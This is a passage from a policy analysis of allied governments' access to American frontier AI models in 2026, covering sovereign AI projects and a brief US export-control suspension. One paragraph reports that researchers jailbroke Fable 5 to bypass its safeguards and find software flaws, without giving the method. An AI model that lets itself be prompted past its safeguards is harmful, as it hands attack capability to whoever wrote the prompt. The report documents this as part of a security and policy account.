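Governments have discussed access several times since the June cut-off, but they have promised very little. On 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes' cyber security agencies jointly warned that frontier models would transform attack and defence within months. They urged business leaders to fix flaws faster, replace unsupported systems, rehearse for breaches and use AI in their own defences. The text, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), does not cover how allies would get the models, although Washington had cut foreigners off from the newest ones less than two weeks before. It places no obligation on the five governments, and its signatories do not decide export policy.

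The interior and security ministers of the same countries went a little further in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. In the Five Country Ministerial communiqué (2026), they committed to working more closely with industry, including by "enabling timely access to frontier models" for secure innovation and cyber security. They did not specify who would get access, who would provide it or how soon. The commitment could be an American promise to allies or a plan for all five countries to ask companies for early access.

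The UK government's *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (2026), published as a policy paper, has no mechanism for enforcing the pledge. Defence ministers were not party to it, and neither was the US Commerce Department, which had imposed the June controls. The ministers who issued it also discussed which features of a model should bring extra government scrutiny, which could easily lead to tighter limits. The pledge still has some diplomatic use, because Australian officials can quote it to Washington if access stops again.

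The most direct attempt to guarantee access came at the G7 summit in Evian, France. At the opening dinner on 15 June, several leaders and officials raised a "trusted partners" scheme with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It would give approved countries or companies access to advanced American models despite the restrictions. Reuters got these details from unnamed diplomats, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*.

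Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told leaders and AI executives at a lunch that sharing was in the "mutual interest" of both sides, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron of France said that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, and that he expected progress within weeks, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

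The leaders did not put the scheme in writing. They adopted nine joint statements, and none is about access to models. Macron (2026) listed the statements at the end of the summit, in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*. In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss AI's opportunities and risks, and a group of cyber experts to share more information. They also called on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions", but that passage is about energy and other commodities.

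Macron said the leaders had agreed to build a platform on which democracies would set common standards for frontier models, and that ministers would finalise it in September. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that on 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was still discussing a "technology stability board" to test models before release, and that nobody had launched one. A month later, G7 digital ministers agreed to cooperate on reporting AI-enabled cyberattacks and to consider common ways of assessing risk. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* mentions no decision on access. The Americans had lifted the June controls by then, which probably made the question of access less urgent.

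None of these texts legally binds the United States to supply a model, and neither does the supply-chain declaration that ten governments signed in San Francisco in November. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that the United States expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the declaration within days. The memoranda with AI companies are statements of intent. The AUKUS exemption does have legal force, but it covers defence trade and would have to be extended to frontier models.

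### Whether the offers are worth enough

The June cut-off is a discouraging test of the bargaining strategy. Australia had signed a critical minerals framework with President Trump eight months earlier, and it hosts Pine Gap, one of the most sensitive American intelligence sites abroad. Britain had a technology deal with Washington and memoranda with three AI companies. Users in both countries lost Fable along with everyone else. Merchant could reply that neither country had a written exemption, which she proposes. But the episode shows that goodwill and a mineral agreement are not enough by themselves to guarantee access.

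Her plan also depends on whether Australia can bargain without threatening to withhold anything. Merchant thinks a close ally shouldn't make such threats, because Washington's trust in it as a supplier makes its assets valuable. She calls this "cooperative leverage" and gives AUKUS as an example of the technology an ally can gain through that trust. But if American officials expect Australian gallium whatever happens, they have little reason to offer access to models in return. The American and Japanese governments also back the first gallium refinery, so Washington already has a stake in part of what Australia would be offering.

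Data centres are a better bargaining tool because Australia hasn't approved most of them yet, so it can make approval conditional on access without breaking a promise or damaging the alliance. It would have to set that condition before construction, and Marles has not made the negotiation easier by publicly hurrying to bring Anthropic to Australia.

Other countries are competing for the same investment. In November the United States agreed to let Qatar import tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips, according to the US Commerce Department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar belongs to neither the Five Eyes nor NATO, so membership in either is evidently not a condition for a large AI deal. However, the agreement is for chips, so it is not evidence that Washington would guarantee any country access to its best models.

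Macron argues that allies are valuable as customers. If enough of them stopped buying, American companies would lose money and press Washington to keep access open. So far the threat is weak because allies have kept buying. In November, five months after the cut-off, Poland bought Palantir's Maven and OpenAI announced its cyber-defence work with NATO. A large European refusal to buy would probably get more attention in Washington than Australian lithium would, but governments would need something else to buy.

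Small allies have much less to offer. Merchant finds that New Zealand generates too little energy to host frontier model training, and that Britain has expensive electricity and limited land. Canada has land and hydroelectric power, which makes it Australia's closest rival, but it pulled out of trade talks with the United States in August. The G7 discussions did not include Australia or New Zealand, so even a successful trusted-partner scheme might have begun without two of the Five Eyes.

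Some European allies have assets that would matter in a war. In *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* (German Marshall Fund, 2026), Kliman points to Germany's skilled workforce, Türkiye's low-cost factories and the location of Poland and Romania near a possible front line. The five leading European defence start-ups have already won eight contracts with the American government, and their five American counterparts have won six with European governments. These assets help allies produce and sell weapons, but Kliman does not show that allies can trade them for access to AI models.

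Daniel Kliman's guidelines are more useful for deciding what to ask for. He wants governments to divide sovereignty into kinds, such as control over data, operations and purchasing, and to decide which they must protect fully and which they can share. He would begin cooperation on military AI with logistics, cyber defence and the processing of surveillance data, where Americans and Europeans disagree less than about strikes. A small ally could follow this by keeping control of its own data and asking for guaranteed access only to cyber-defence models, which would be much easier for Washington to promise than parity in everything.

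The United States Studies Centre wants trusted allies to get priority access, or a tiered system in which security agencies and vetted defenders can use the more powerful models. It notes reports that Britain is lobbying for a list of approved countries. Small allies would do better if such a list covered all the Five Eyes or all of NATO, because countries like New Zealand or Estonia would be included without having to offer something Washington needs.

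## The view that allies should own the AI their forces depend on

Even if Washington drew up a list of approved countries, American officials would decide who stayed on it. Some politicians, officers and companies in allied countries therefore conclude that their forces need sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country, or a group it trusts, can run, change and keep running without another state's consent. They accept that it may be weaker than the best American AI, so their case depends on how much weaker it would be and which military tasks would suffer.

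### A reserve against a shutdown

The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* (2026) cites the June suspension to argue that a government which relies on foreign AI for essential work gives another state the power to switch it off. It concedes that the American laboratories will always be a step ahead, but argues that a country with its own model would find a shutdown inconvenient rather than crippling.

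The article usefully compares such a model to Australia's strategic fuel reserve. A country that stores fuel still imports it, and the stored fuel doesn't have to be better than the imported kind. An ally could likewise use American models every day and keep its own for emergencies. Its own model would then only have to handle essential work for some months, which is far cheaper than matching the frontier. But the forces would need to do some of their ordinary work on it, so that staff wouldn't have to learn it during a crisis.

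Some advocates argue that allies need more than a backup system for targeting and intelligence. Gundbert Scherf, co-head of the German defence company Helsing, said while launching a product in November 2026 that such a critical capability has to be sovereign, according to Infobae's *Alemania excluyó a Palantir, empresa estadounidense de software, de la lista* (2026). British ministers make a broader argument about the concentration of AI computing. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech she gave as technology secretary, Kendall (2026) said that five companies control 70 per cent of the world's AI computing, up from around 60 per cent a year earlier, and concluded that Britain needs "greater control".

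Oren (2026) reports in *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* that Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has called European officials reckless for turning away from American technology. Karp has contracts to lose, but an army does take a risk when it gives up a working system for one that has only been promised.

### The five layers

A country can own just some of the layers of an AI system. The layers are the chips, the data centre that houses them, the model, the platform that connects the model to users, and the data.

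How quickly a cut-off would hurt an ally depends on what is cut off. When a company switches off a hosted model, users lose it the same evening, as they lost Fable. A platform on the ally's own servers can keep working without its maker, but it slowly becomes less compatible with the systems around it if it gets no repairs or updates. Chips that an ally has already installed also keep working, so a ban on new ones would take years to do its full damage. With data, the danger is instead that another state reads them.

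American companies design nearly all the chips that Western AI projects use, and none of the European or British efforts would change that soon. Allies can tolerate dependence on chips longer than on any other part of an AI system. The model is the most urgent part to secure, at least for work that cannot stop.

Thoughtworks' *Sovereign AI addresses the wrong dependency* points out that a model trained and hosted at home can still go down, so its users need a tested fallback too.

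### France

France has some domestic capability at every layer of AI except chips. On 16 December 2025, its armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with Mistral, the Paris company that makes Europe's best-known language models. The agreement gives all the armed forces, and public bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission, access to Mistral's models, software and services, according to CNA's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*. Mistral will adapt its models to defence data and run them on French infrastructure. The agreement lasts three years, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. Its value is not public.

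The ministry's specialists had already built a tool of their own, GenIAl, to avoid the delays and costs of outside contractors. It opened to staff in December 2024, a year before GenAI.mil, and offers a chatbot, translation and summaries. It runs open-weight models on the military's own network, and the ministry regularly replaces them with newer ones. It had passed 100,000 users by the end of 2025, according to LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI*. GenIAl is therefore evidence that an ally can provide everyday AI to its forces at a respectable scale without an American host.

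France has a supercomputer called Asgard at Mont-Valérien, near Paris, for training models on secret data. It is not connected to the internet and is unrelated to Britain's Project Asgard. Inside Telecom's *France Builds Decentralized AI Mesh to Survive US CLOUD ACT Chokehold* puts French military AI funding at €600 million under the long-term military budget law, plus €200 million for 2024 and 2025. These sums are modest, given that Britain is paying Google £400 million for one cloud contract.

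Arcadia, France's unfinished alternative to Maven, would combine battlefield data into a single picture for commanders. Mistral, Thales and Safran are among the companies involved. Alexandre Lahousse, deputy head of the French arms procurement agency, told Reuters that the agency would award at least some contracts by the end of 2026 and have a version ready for the field by mid-2027, according to CNA's *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence*.

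France wanted European money for Arcadia but did not get it. The shortlisted bidders include about ten manufacturers from several countries, while Brussels judged Arcadia, for now, "too typically French", according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026).

### The countries that have declined Palantir

Germany has given the clearest refusal. In April 2026 Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the cyber branch of the German armed forces, ruled out Palantir for a planned military cloud. He acknowledged that NATO uses Maven and that German officers benefit from its findings. But he said that Palantir's own staff operate the software at NATO, and that giving industry employees access to Germany's national data was unthinkable, according to dpa-AFX's *Palantir-Aktie in Rot* (2026).

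Palantir replied that it could install the system without an internet connection, according to the Turkish news report *Alman ordusundan ABD'li Palantir'e "veri güvenliği" engeli*. That addresses concerns about remote control, but Daum was worried about having the company's engineers on site. His objection would apply equally to engineers from a French or even a German company. Training soldiers to run the software would address it better than switching to software from another country.

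About 20 companies had applied for the German project, and the three finalists were Almato of Stuttgart, Orcrist of Berlin and ChapsVision of Paris. In September the armed forces were studying 30 offers for software that evaluates battlefield data and planned to introduce a Palantir alternative in 2027, according to *Bundeswehr plant 2027 Einführung von Palantir-Alternative* (2026). This may be separate from the cloud project.

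By November Germany had shortlisted a handful of products for its data platform, and Palantir's was not among them. A person familiar with the choice told Reuters that none would match Palantir but that they should provide about 80 per cent of what the forces need within a year. This figure is hard to judge without knowing what is in the other 20 per cent, because an army can do without attractive maps more easily than without a link to its artillery.

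One competitor is Clarity, the Helsing product that Scherf was launching. Helsing says Clarity uses hundreds of AI agents to study satellite images, drone video and written reports, then proposes targets for a human to approve. The company told Reuters that the German brigade in Lithuania could have a first version within months. Helsing has an alliance with Mistral, which gives the German weapons company a European source of models. TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* mentions €5 billion alongside the alliance, but that figure is very probably Helsing's valuation. Neither company has publicly shown what the alliance has put into service.

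Other NATO members are less decided:

- **The Netherlands** uses some Palantir software and wants a European replacement within two years. Parliament passed a motion in 2025 to reduce the dependence, according to Euronews (2026).
- **Denmark** is looking for local alternatives.
- **Poland** was considering domestic products for its security services in July, according to The Star's *Palantir faces growing continental backlash* (2026), and bought Maven for its armed forces in November.

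Switzerland, which is not in NATO, has turned Palantir down at least nine times. Britain remains a customer, although Euronews cites a parliamentary report that found Palantir's role gives the government an "unacceptable point of weakness".

Allies reluctant to buy from Palantir have not agreed on a replacement. On 17 July President Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised to develop a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defence, starting with Arcadia (Stanciuc, 2026, *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*). Seven weeks later Politico published internal German notes in which officials feared swapping dependence on an American company for dependence on a French one. The officials also did not want Arcadia to undermine Germany's own platform (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem*). France and Germany each have an interest in owning their own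 system, so the argument for sovereignty tends to produce one system per country unless governments agree to share ownership.

### The British sovereign model

Cosine, a London company founded in 2023, is building Lumen Sovereign, which it calls Britain's first sovereign frontier model. BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK, Leonardo UK, BT and several banks have signed memoranda to help design it, according to Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026). Cosine will train the model from scratch on its own data instead of adapting an existing open model, and customers will be able to run it on their own computers with no outside connection.

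Thoughtworks describes Lumen as backed by £500 million of government money, which is the size of the government's whole Sovereign AI programme, a fund that invests in many companies. Cosine has received time on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia chips. The largest American sites have hundreds of thousands, so Lumen is unlikely to rival the best American models. The first uses Cosine lists are mostly civilian, such as checks on bank customers, legal documents and clinical trials, though they also include cyber security.

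Cosine aimed to have the model ready by the end of 2026. techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government*, written in October by Cosine's partner Telefónica Tech, still describes it as in development. The memoranda cover the design phase and do not oblige the defence companies to buy anything.

On 2 December the British government announced the first two winners of a £180 million programme that makes it an early customer for British AI companies. One of them, Arondite, will help the defence ministry run AI across its systems, including at the front, and already works with the Royal Navy's commandos and an airborne brigade, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. Arondite's "Sovereign Harness", Britain's newest sovereign project, covers the software around a model. Owning that software is sensible because a force that controls it can replace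 an American model with another when it has to.

### The EU's technological sovereignty package

The European Commission announced its European Technological Sovereignty Package in early June 2026, days before the suspension. It includes an open-source strategy, meant to produce AI tools "grown" in the EU, and a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The act would sort the cloud services that public bodies buy into four tiers. The lowest tier requires basic cyber security, and the highest requires full EU ownership, staff with EU clearance and no transfer of data outside the EU.

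The act is a proposal that member governments and the European Parliament must agree on before it binds anyone. Even then it may not apply to the armed forces, because the EU treaties leave national security to each member. Defence ministries could still use the tiers voluntarily, which would be useful because NATO's members have no common definition of a sovereign cloud.

The table shows which layers each effort covers.

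| Effort | Chips | Data centre | Model | Platform | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | American | Own network; Asgard for secret training | Mistral's and open-weight models | Arcadia, due in the field by mid-2027 | Stay under French control |
| Helsing and Mistral | Not covered | The customer's choice | Mistral's | Clarity, first version offered within months | The customer's |
| Germany's Palantir alternative | Not covered | A private military cloud | Undecided | Shortlist; planned for 2027 | The main reason for the project |
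| Cosine and its partners | American | Isambard-AI for training; the customer's own for use | Lumen Sovereign, in development | Arondite's harness, a separate contract | Stay with the customer |
| EU package | Little effect soon | Sovereignty tiers, proposed | Open-source tools, planned | Through open-source tools, if at all | Kept in the EU at the top tier |

### How far behind the frontier an ally would be

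The quickest way for an ally to own a good model is to adopt an open-weight one, so the gap between the best open and closed models is a fair measure of what the ally gives up. The Cipher Brief reported in June 2026 that open Chinese models trailed the best American ones by three to six months. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, acknowledged a gap of that size when it released its V4 model. Epoch AI, an American research group, estimated a gap of about seven months, meaning that the open model does roughly what the best closed one did seven months before.

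The gap is larger for a NATO army than this suggests, because the best open models are Chinese. A downloaded copy sends no data to China unless someone connects it to an outside network, but its training may have taught it behaviour that no inspection of the files would find. Congress has banned DeepSeek in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, so an ally that used it would have trouble connecting to American systems. Mistral's models are politically acceptable but weaker than the leading American ones.

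RUSI, the London defence think tank, says the gap between open and closed models has "narrowed sharply" for cyber tasks, with some open models close to the frontier on tests. Closed models are still better at the hardest part, working out how to exploit a flaw. Results also depend heavily on the tools around a model and the skill of its operator. In late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model and the group's own supporting software to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets.

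Closing the gap would cost far more than any ally has committed. In September Cosine, BT, Leonardo and others asked the British government for at least £20 billion over five years to pay for computing, electricity and data centres as well as models, according to ITPro's *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*. The request is forty times the size of the Sovereign AI programme but about a twentieth of the US$500 billion that Merchant cites for frontier development, so no ally is likely to close the gap alone.

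A European army preparing to fight Russia may not need a model as good as the best American ones. In the Los Angeles Times' *Wary of Washington, Europe frets it will be left behind*, Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, said that Russia lags far behind in both talent and data centres but could work with China. Even without such cooperation, Russia can download China's open models. A European model would therefore need to be at least as good as the best open Chinese one, which is weaker than Claude or GPT but better than Mistral's models. It would need to be better still if China gave Russia its unpublished models.

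### Whether armed forces could use the newest model anyway

The Cipher Brief calls the American lead over Chinese models "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. Aaron Estes, a former American defence and intelligence official, told the site that once models are good enough, success depends on speed of deployment, access to operational data and links to command systems. If so, an ally with a seven-month-old model and well-organised data would do better than one with the newest model but no such data.

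Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, gives good reasons to expect delay. Steckler, a former army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles into eight groups, including technical problems, military culture, purchasing rules and testing. One of his examples is the US Army's new fitness test, which the army began designing in 2013 and settled on in 2025.

But replacing a model inside a platform already in use is much quicker than introducing the platform. Steckler's own figures for Maven, from an official at an American intelligence agency, show this. Computer vision, an older kind of AI that recognises objects in images, raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Claude raised it to 5,000. An ally without a frontier model could have missed that fivefold gain.

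It is unclear how much that gain helped in the war. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of their 2026 air campaign against Iran, or about 340 a day, well below the 1,000 a day that staff could process before Claude. The comparison is rough, because staff examine many targets that are never struck and an average hides the busiest days. Still, the number of targets staff could process probably did not limit the campaign. Steckler notes that the speed has not brought strategic success.

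The argument about slow absorption is therefore strongest for an ally that is starting from nothing. Germany will gain more in 2027 from having any working platform than from having a better model on it. Once the platform is in daily use, a weaker model will be a greater disadvantage.

### Ukraine's cheap AI

Ukraine is the best evidence that an army can benefit greatly from AI without the newest models. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian start-up, sells a guidance module for about $300. The pilot selects a target, and if jamming then cuts the radio link, the module keeps the drone on course. Steckler reports that a study by CSIS, a Washington think tank, found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

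If a drone costs $500 and 15 in 100 reach their targets, the army pays about $3,300 for each one that arrives. If a $300 module on every drone raises arrivals to 75 in 100, that falls to about $1,070. Not every drone that arrives destroys its target, and precision remains low, but this is still a large return from a program small enough to run on the drone.

A frontier language model would not help that drone, because the model is too large to run on board and jamming would cut the drone's connection to a data centre. Even ordinary object-recognition models perform about 30 per cent worse on small devices than in the laboratory. Newer models developed in California do not ease the limits at the front, which are weight, battery power and connection.

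Ukraine's success has limits too. Each of its unmanned systems still needs at least one human pilot, and the head of The Fourth Law called progress on swarms "overstated". Ukraine also depends on American technology. It uses Maven widely, and many of its drones carry Nvidia processors. In November it reported further disruptions to its access to SpaceX's satellite service along the entire front. Ukraine owns the part it has to change every few weeks and relies on foreign technology for much of the rest, which is a more realistic model for a small ally than complete independence.

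Ukraine also has data that American companies cannot supply, and has begun to share them. In August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Avengers AI Labs, a database of images from thousands of battlefield cameras and infrared sensors. British companies can train their own models on its millions of labelled examples of tanks, guns and drones, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. Those images are probably more useful than a better general model for recognising a Russian vehicle under a net.

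### Which tasks need the frontier

Most military uses of AI do not need the newest model. Drone guidance and image recognition depend on small specialised models and good data. Translation, summaries, maintenance and paperwork need a competent language model, which GenIAl's users already have. In June 2025, the Los Angeles Times described data processing, surveillance and drones as within Europe's abilities.

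Intelligence analysis and planning fall in between. A better model misses less and can work longer without help, but a staff that has connected its own databases can do much of the job with an older one. Germany's bet on 80 per cent is reasonable for this kind of work.

Finding unknown software flaws is the clear case for needing frontier models, because defenders have to find the flaws before attackers do. Slow military adoption offers little protection here, since a few specialists can start using a new model the day they get it. Vollmer gave advanced cyber capabilities as his example of what Europe would lack.

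An ally could reasonably own the AI for the first two groups and rent American models for cyber defence. Renting is also less risky for cyber defence than it looks, because once an engineer has repaired a flaw that a model found, the repair stays in place even if access is cut off. A headquarters that loses its planning tool during an operation has nothing comparable to fall back on.

### Whether national systems would divide the alliance

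Palantir warned Germany in April that staying outside Maven could make it harder to operate with allies. German officers answered that national software could connect fully to NATO's systems. They have some evidence for this, since SitaWare, made by the Danish company Systematic, already serves both the German armed forces and parts of NATO. But in November the head of the German army, Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, still listed interoperability among the open questions, noting that "we always fight in alliances."

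Connecting different systems takes work that someone has to plan and pay for, and France is now using its contracts to make suppliers do some of it. Its procurement agency is rewriting its standard clauses to require open systems that can take in AI from start-ups and from the ministry, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026). The German officials who distrust Arcadia accept that they will have to exchange information with it so that any system Germany builds can work alongside Arcadia.

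If every ally ran the same American platform with the same model inside, one dispute in Washington or one hidden flaw could affect all of them at once, whereas several connected systems would fail separately. For the same reason, the British companies that asked for £20 billion wanted no critical service in their country to depend on one model, supplier or cloud.

The charge is more convincing about money. Derk Boswijk, the Dutch minister for arms procurement, told Reuters that Europe has plenty of knowledge about military AI but that it is "very fragmented". France, Germany and the Netherlands are each about to pay for much the same software. If each reaches 80 per cent of what Palantir offers, all three will have paid to build the same capabilities and none will have built the remaining 20 per cent.

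Governments could avoid some of this by sharing the expensive layers and keeping the sensitive ones national. They could jointly own a data centre or model, for example, while each army kept its own data and decided who could see them. France and Germany could test this in 2027, when both expect to have a platform in service, by connecting the two platforms to each other and to NATO's Maven in an exercise. That would be before either country had spent too much to change course.

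## Whether Washington can be relied on to keep access open

How much an ally should spend on its own AI depends partly on how likely the United States is to withhold American AI. Washington has withheld frontier models from its allies once, for 18 days in June 2026. The interruption seems to have done allied forces little harm, but the Commerce Department imposed it with a single letter, without explaining its reasons in detail, and kept the power to do it again.

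### The June cut-off

Allied access was widening at the start of June. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations a model unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they can fix the flaws before attackers use them. In April about 50 organisations, most of them American, received the model, Claude Mythos Preview. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries. The Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* names Australia, Canada, New Zealand, France, Germany, Japan and eight others, though some accounts leave out Canada and New Zealand. The newspaper's unnamed sources said that NATO had also been given access.

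On the same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which is meant to give the US government a first look at new models. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then volunteer to give the government such a model up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and to choose those partners with officials. The period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

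Trump's order neither includes allied ministries among the trusted partners nor excludes them. Because the threshold is secret, allies cannot tell which future models the arrangement will cover. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which sets out in published law when regulators may demand access to a model. A clause in the order offers some reassurance by stating that its section on new models authorises no compulsory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department used a different law to require a licence for two new models.

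Those models were Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 to bypass its safeguards, and used it to identify software flaws. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic on 12 June without specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

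Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several of its older models and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The company clearly stood to benefit from that finding, but if it is right, the cut-off protected very little.

Lutnick had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans, but his letter also covered foreigners living in the United States, so blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough. Because he threatened criminal and civil penalties and allowed no time to build a check of every user's nationality, the company switched both models off for everybody. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Breaking Defense, in *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon* (2026), that the administration must have known a total shutdown was the company's only remaining option.

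The British government spent the following weekend asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Britain had a better claim than most because its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had examined both Fable and Mythos before their release, as a minister told the House of Lords in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That work evidently did not secure Britain's continued access to the models.

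### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, all of them American, and to their foreign employees. A French engineer at a listed company could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but the French government's cyber defenders could not. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

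OpenAI restricted its newest models on the same day, although no licence requirement applied to them. It released GPT-5.6, in versions called Sol, Terra and Luna, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for this and called it a short-term step, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The partners were approved American firms, according to Politico, as cited in The Next Web. An ally that had bought from both companies to protect itself would have been unable to get the newest models from either that week.

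It would still have had OpenAI's previous generation. According to Axios, the European Commission's spokesman pointed out on 1 July that the EU could use GPT-5.5-Cyber while it waited for Mythos. Having a second supplier was therefore some help, although both answer to the US government.

The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 took much longer to reach foreigners. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing it only in September, after months of talks, and by then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving ENISA access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Britain's institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release either, although similar American organisations did, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1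 from UK safety testing body*.

As far as is publicly known, Anthropic made that last decision itself. It may have had ordinary commercial reasons, and OpenAI did let the British institute test GPT-6 Astra before release. But a company whose main product was just shut down over foreign access has good reason to be cautious about sharing its models abroad, even without an order. An ally can therefore lose early access without Washington doing anything the ally could complain about.

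### The law behind the letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular product. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026). So the State Department and the Pentagon, which have the most reason to care about allies, had no formal opportunity to object.

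The letter cited two powers. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used it. The second allows the department to require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied it to all foreigners, including Australians and Danes, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

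The weakest part of the government's case is its claim that using a model counts as exporting it. When an officer in Ottawa types a question to a hosted model, her prompt goes to a data centre and text comes back, but the model never moves. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department does not have that power now.

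The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares access to a model with access to ordinary software. Under American rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though an engineer could work back from it to the source code. The government's best reply is that a model can be copied through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training a new model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay doubts that this reply is enough, since the possibility of copying does not make ordinary programs subject to the rule.

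On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The controls ended a week later, so the court may well never decide the main point.

According to the essay, by contrast, handing over a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes it work, probably is a release of technology, which the department can control. American legal control is therefore clearest over copies, which are hard to take back after delivery, and least certain over hosted services, which a company can switch off in an evening. An ally that relies on a hosted model might win in court but still go without the model until the case ended. Getting a copy requires American permission at the start, and probably again for each new version.

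### Whether any allied force lost a model

There is no public evidence that an allied armed force or a NATO body lost a model it was using. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so no ministry can have built much on it. For the same reason, The Next Web's report that hospitals and government researchers had already made it part of their routines probably describes light use. Anthropic's older models stayed available. Some early Glasswing members also kept access to Mythos Preview, since Lutnick's letter covered only the two newer models. The network company Cisco and the security firm Dragos confirmed that they still had access, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*.

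The NSA had reportedly been using the preview in offensive operations, and people who follow the agency told Breaking Defense they believed the shutdown had not affected it. The NSA, which shares more with the other Five Eyes than any other American intelligence service does, therefore seems to have carried on as before.

NATO was probably still waiting for Mythos on 12 June. CPO Magazine lists it among the organisations that confirmed they would join Glasswing. But according to *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic required every new member to meet its security requirements before getting the model, and ten days is very little time for an international organisation to do that. However, ENISA was in the same group, and heise online, citing Bloomberg, counts it among those that lost access. Neither NATO nor Anthropic has explained publicly what happened. It is also unknown which version,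 if any, Australia's signals intelligence agency was using that week.

British ministers gave no clearer picture. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said the ban had direct implications for defence because the most capable models are now used in drones, counter-drone systems and cyber security. The published remarks do not identify a British system that stopped working. Four days after the cut-off, in a Lords debate on AI and national security, the government minister did not mention the armed forces. A government might well keep quiet about a loss, but the silence also fits Grimm's observation in *Getting frontier access* that if Europe's armed forces and security services use frontier models operationally, they have not told the public.

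The episode is therefore good evidence of how readily Washington will cut off its allies, but it offers almost none about how well their forces would cope. A cut-off in 2028 could be much worse, because some of those forces may by then have used a hosted American model every day for two years.

### The talk before Ankara

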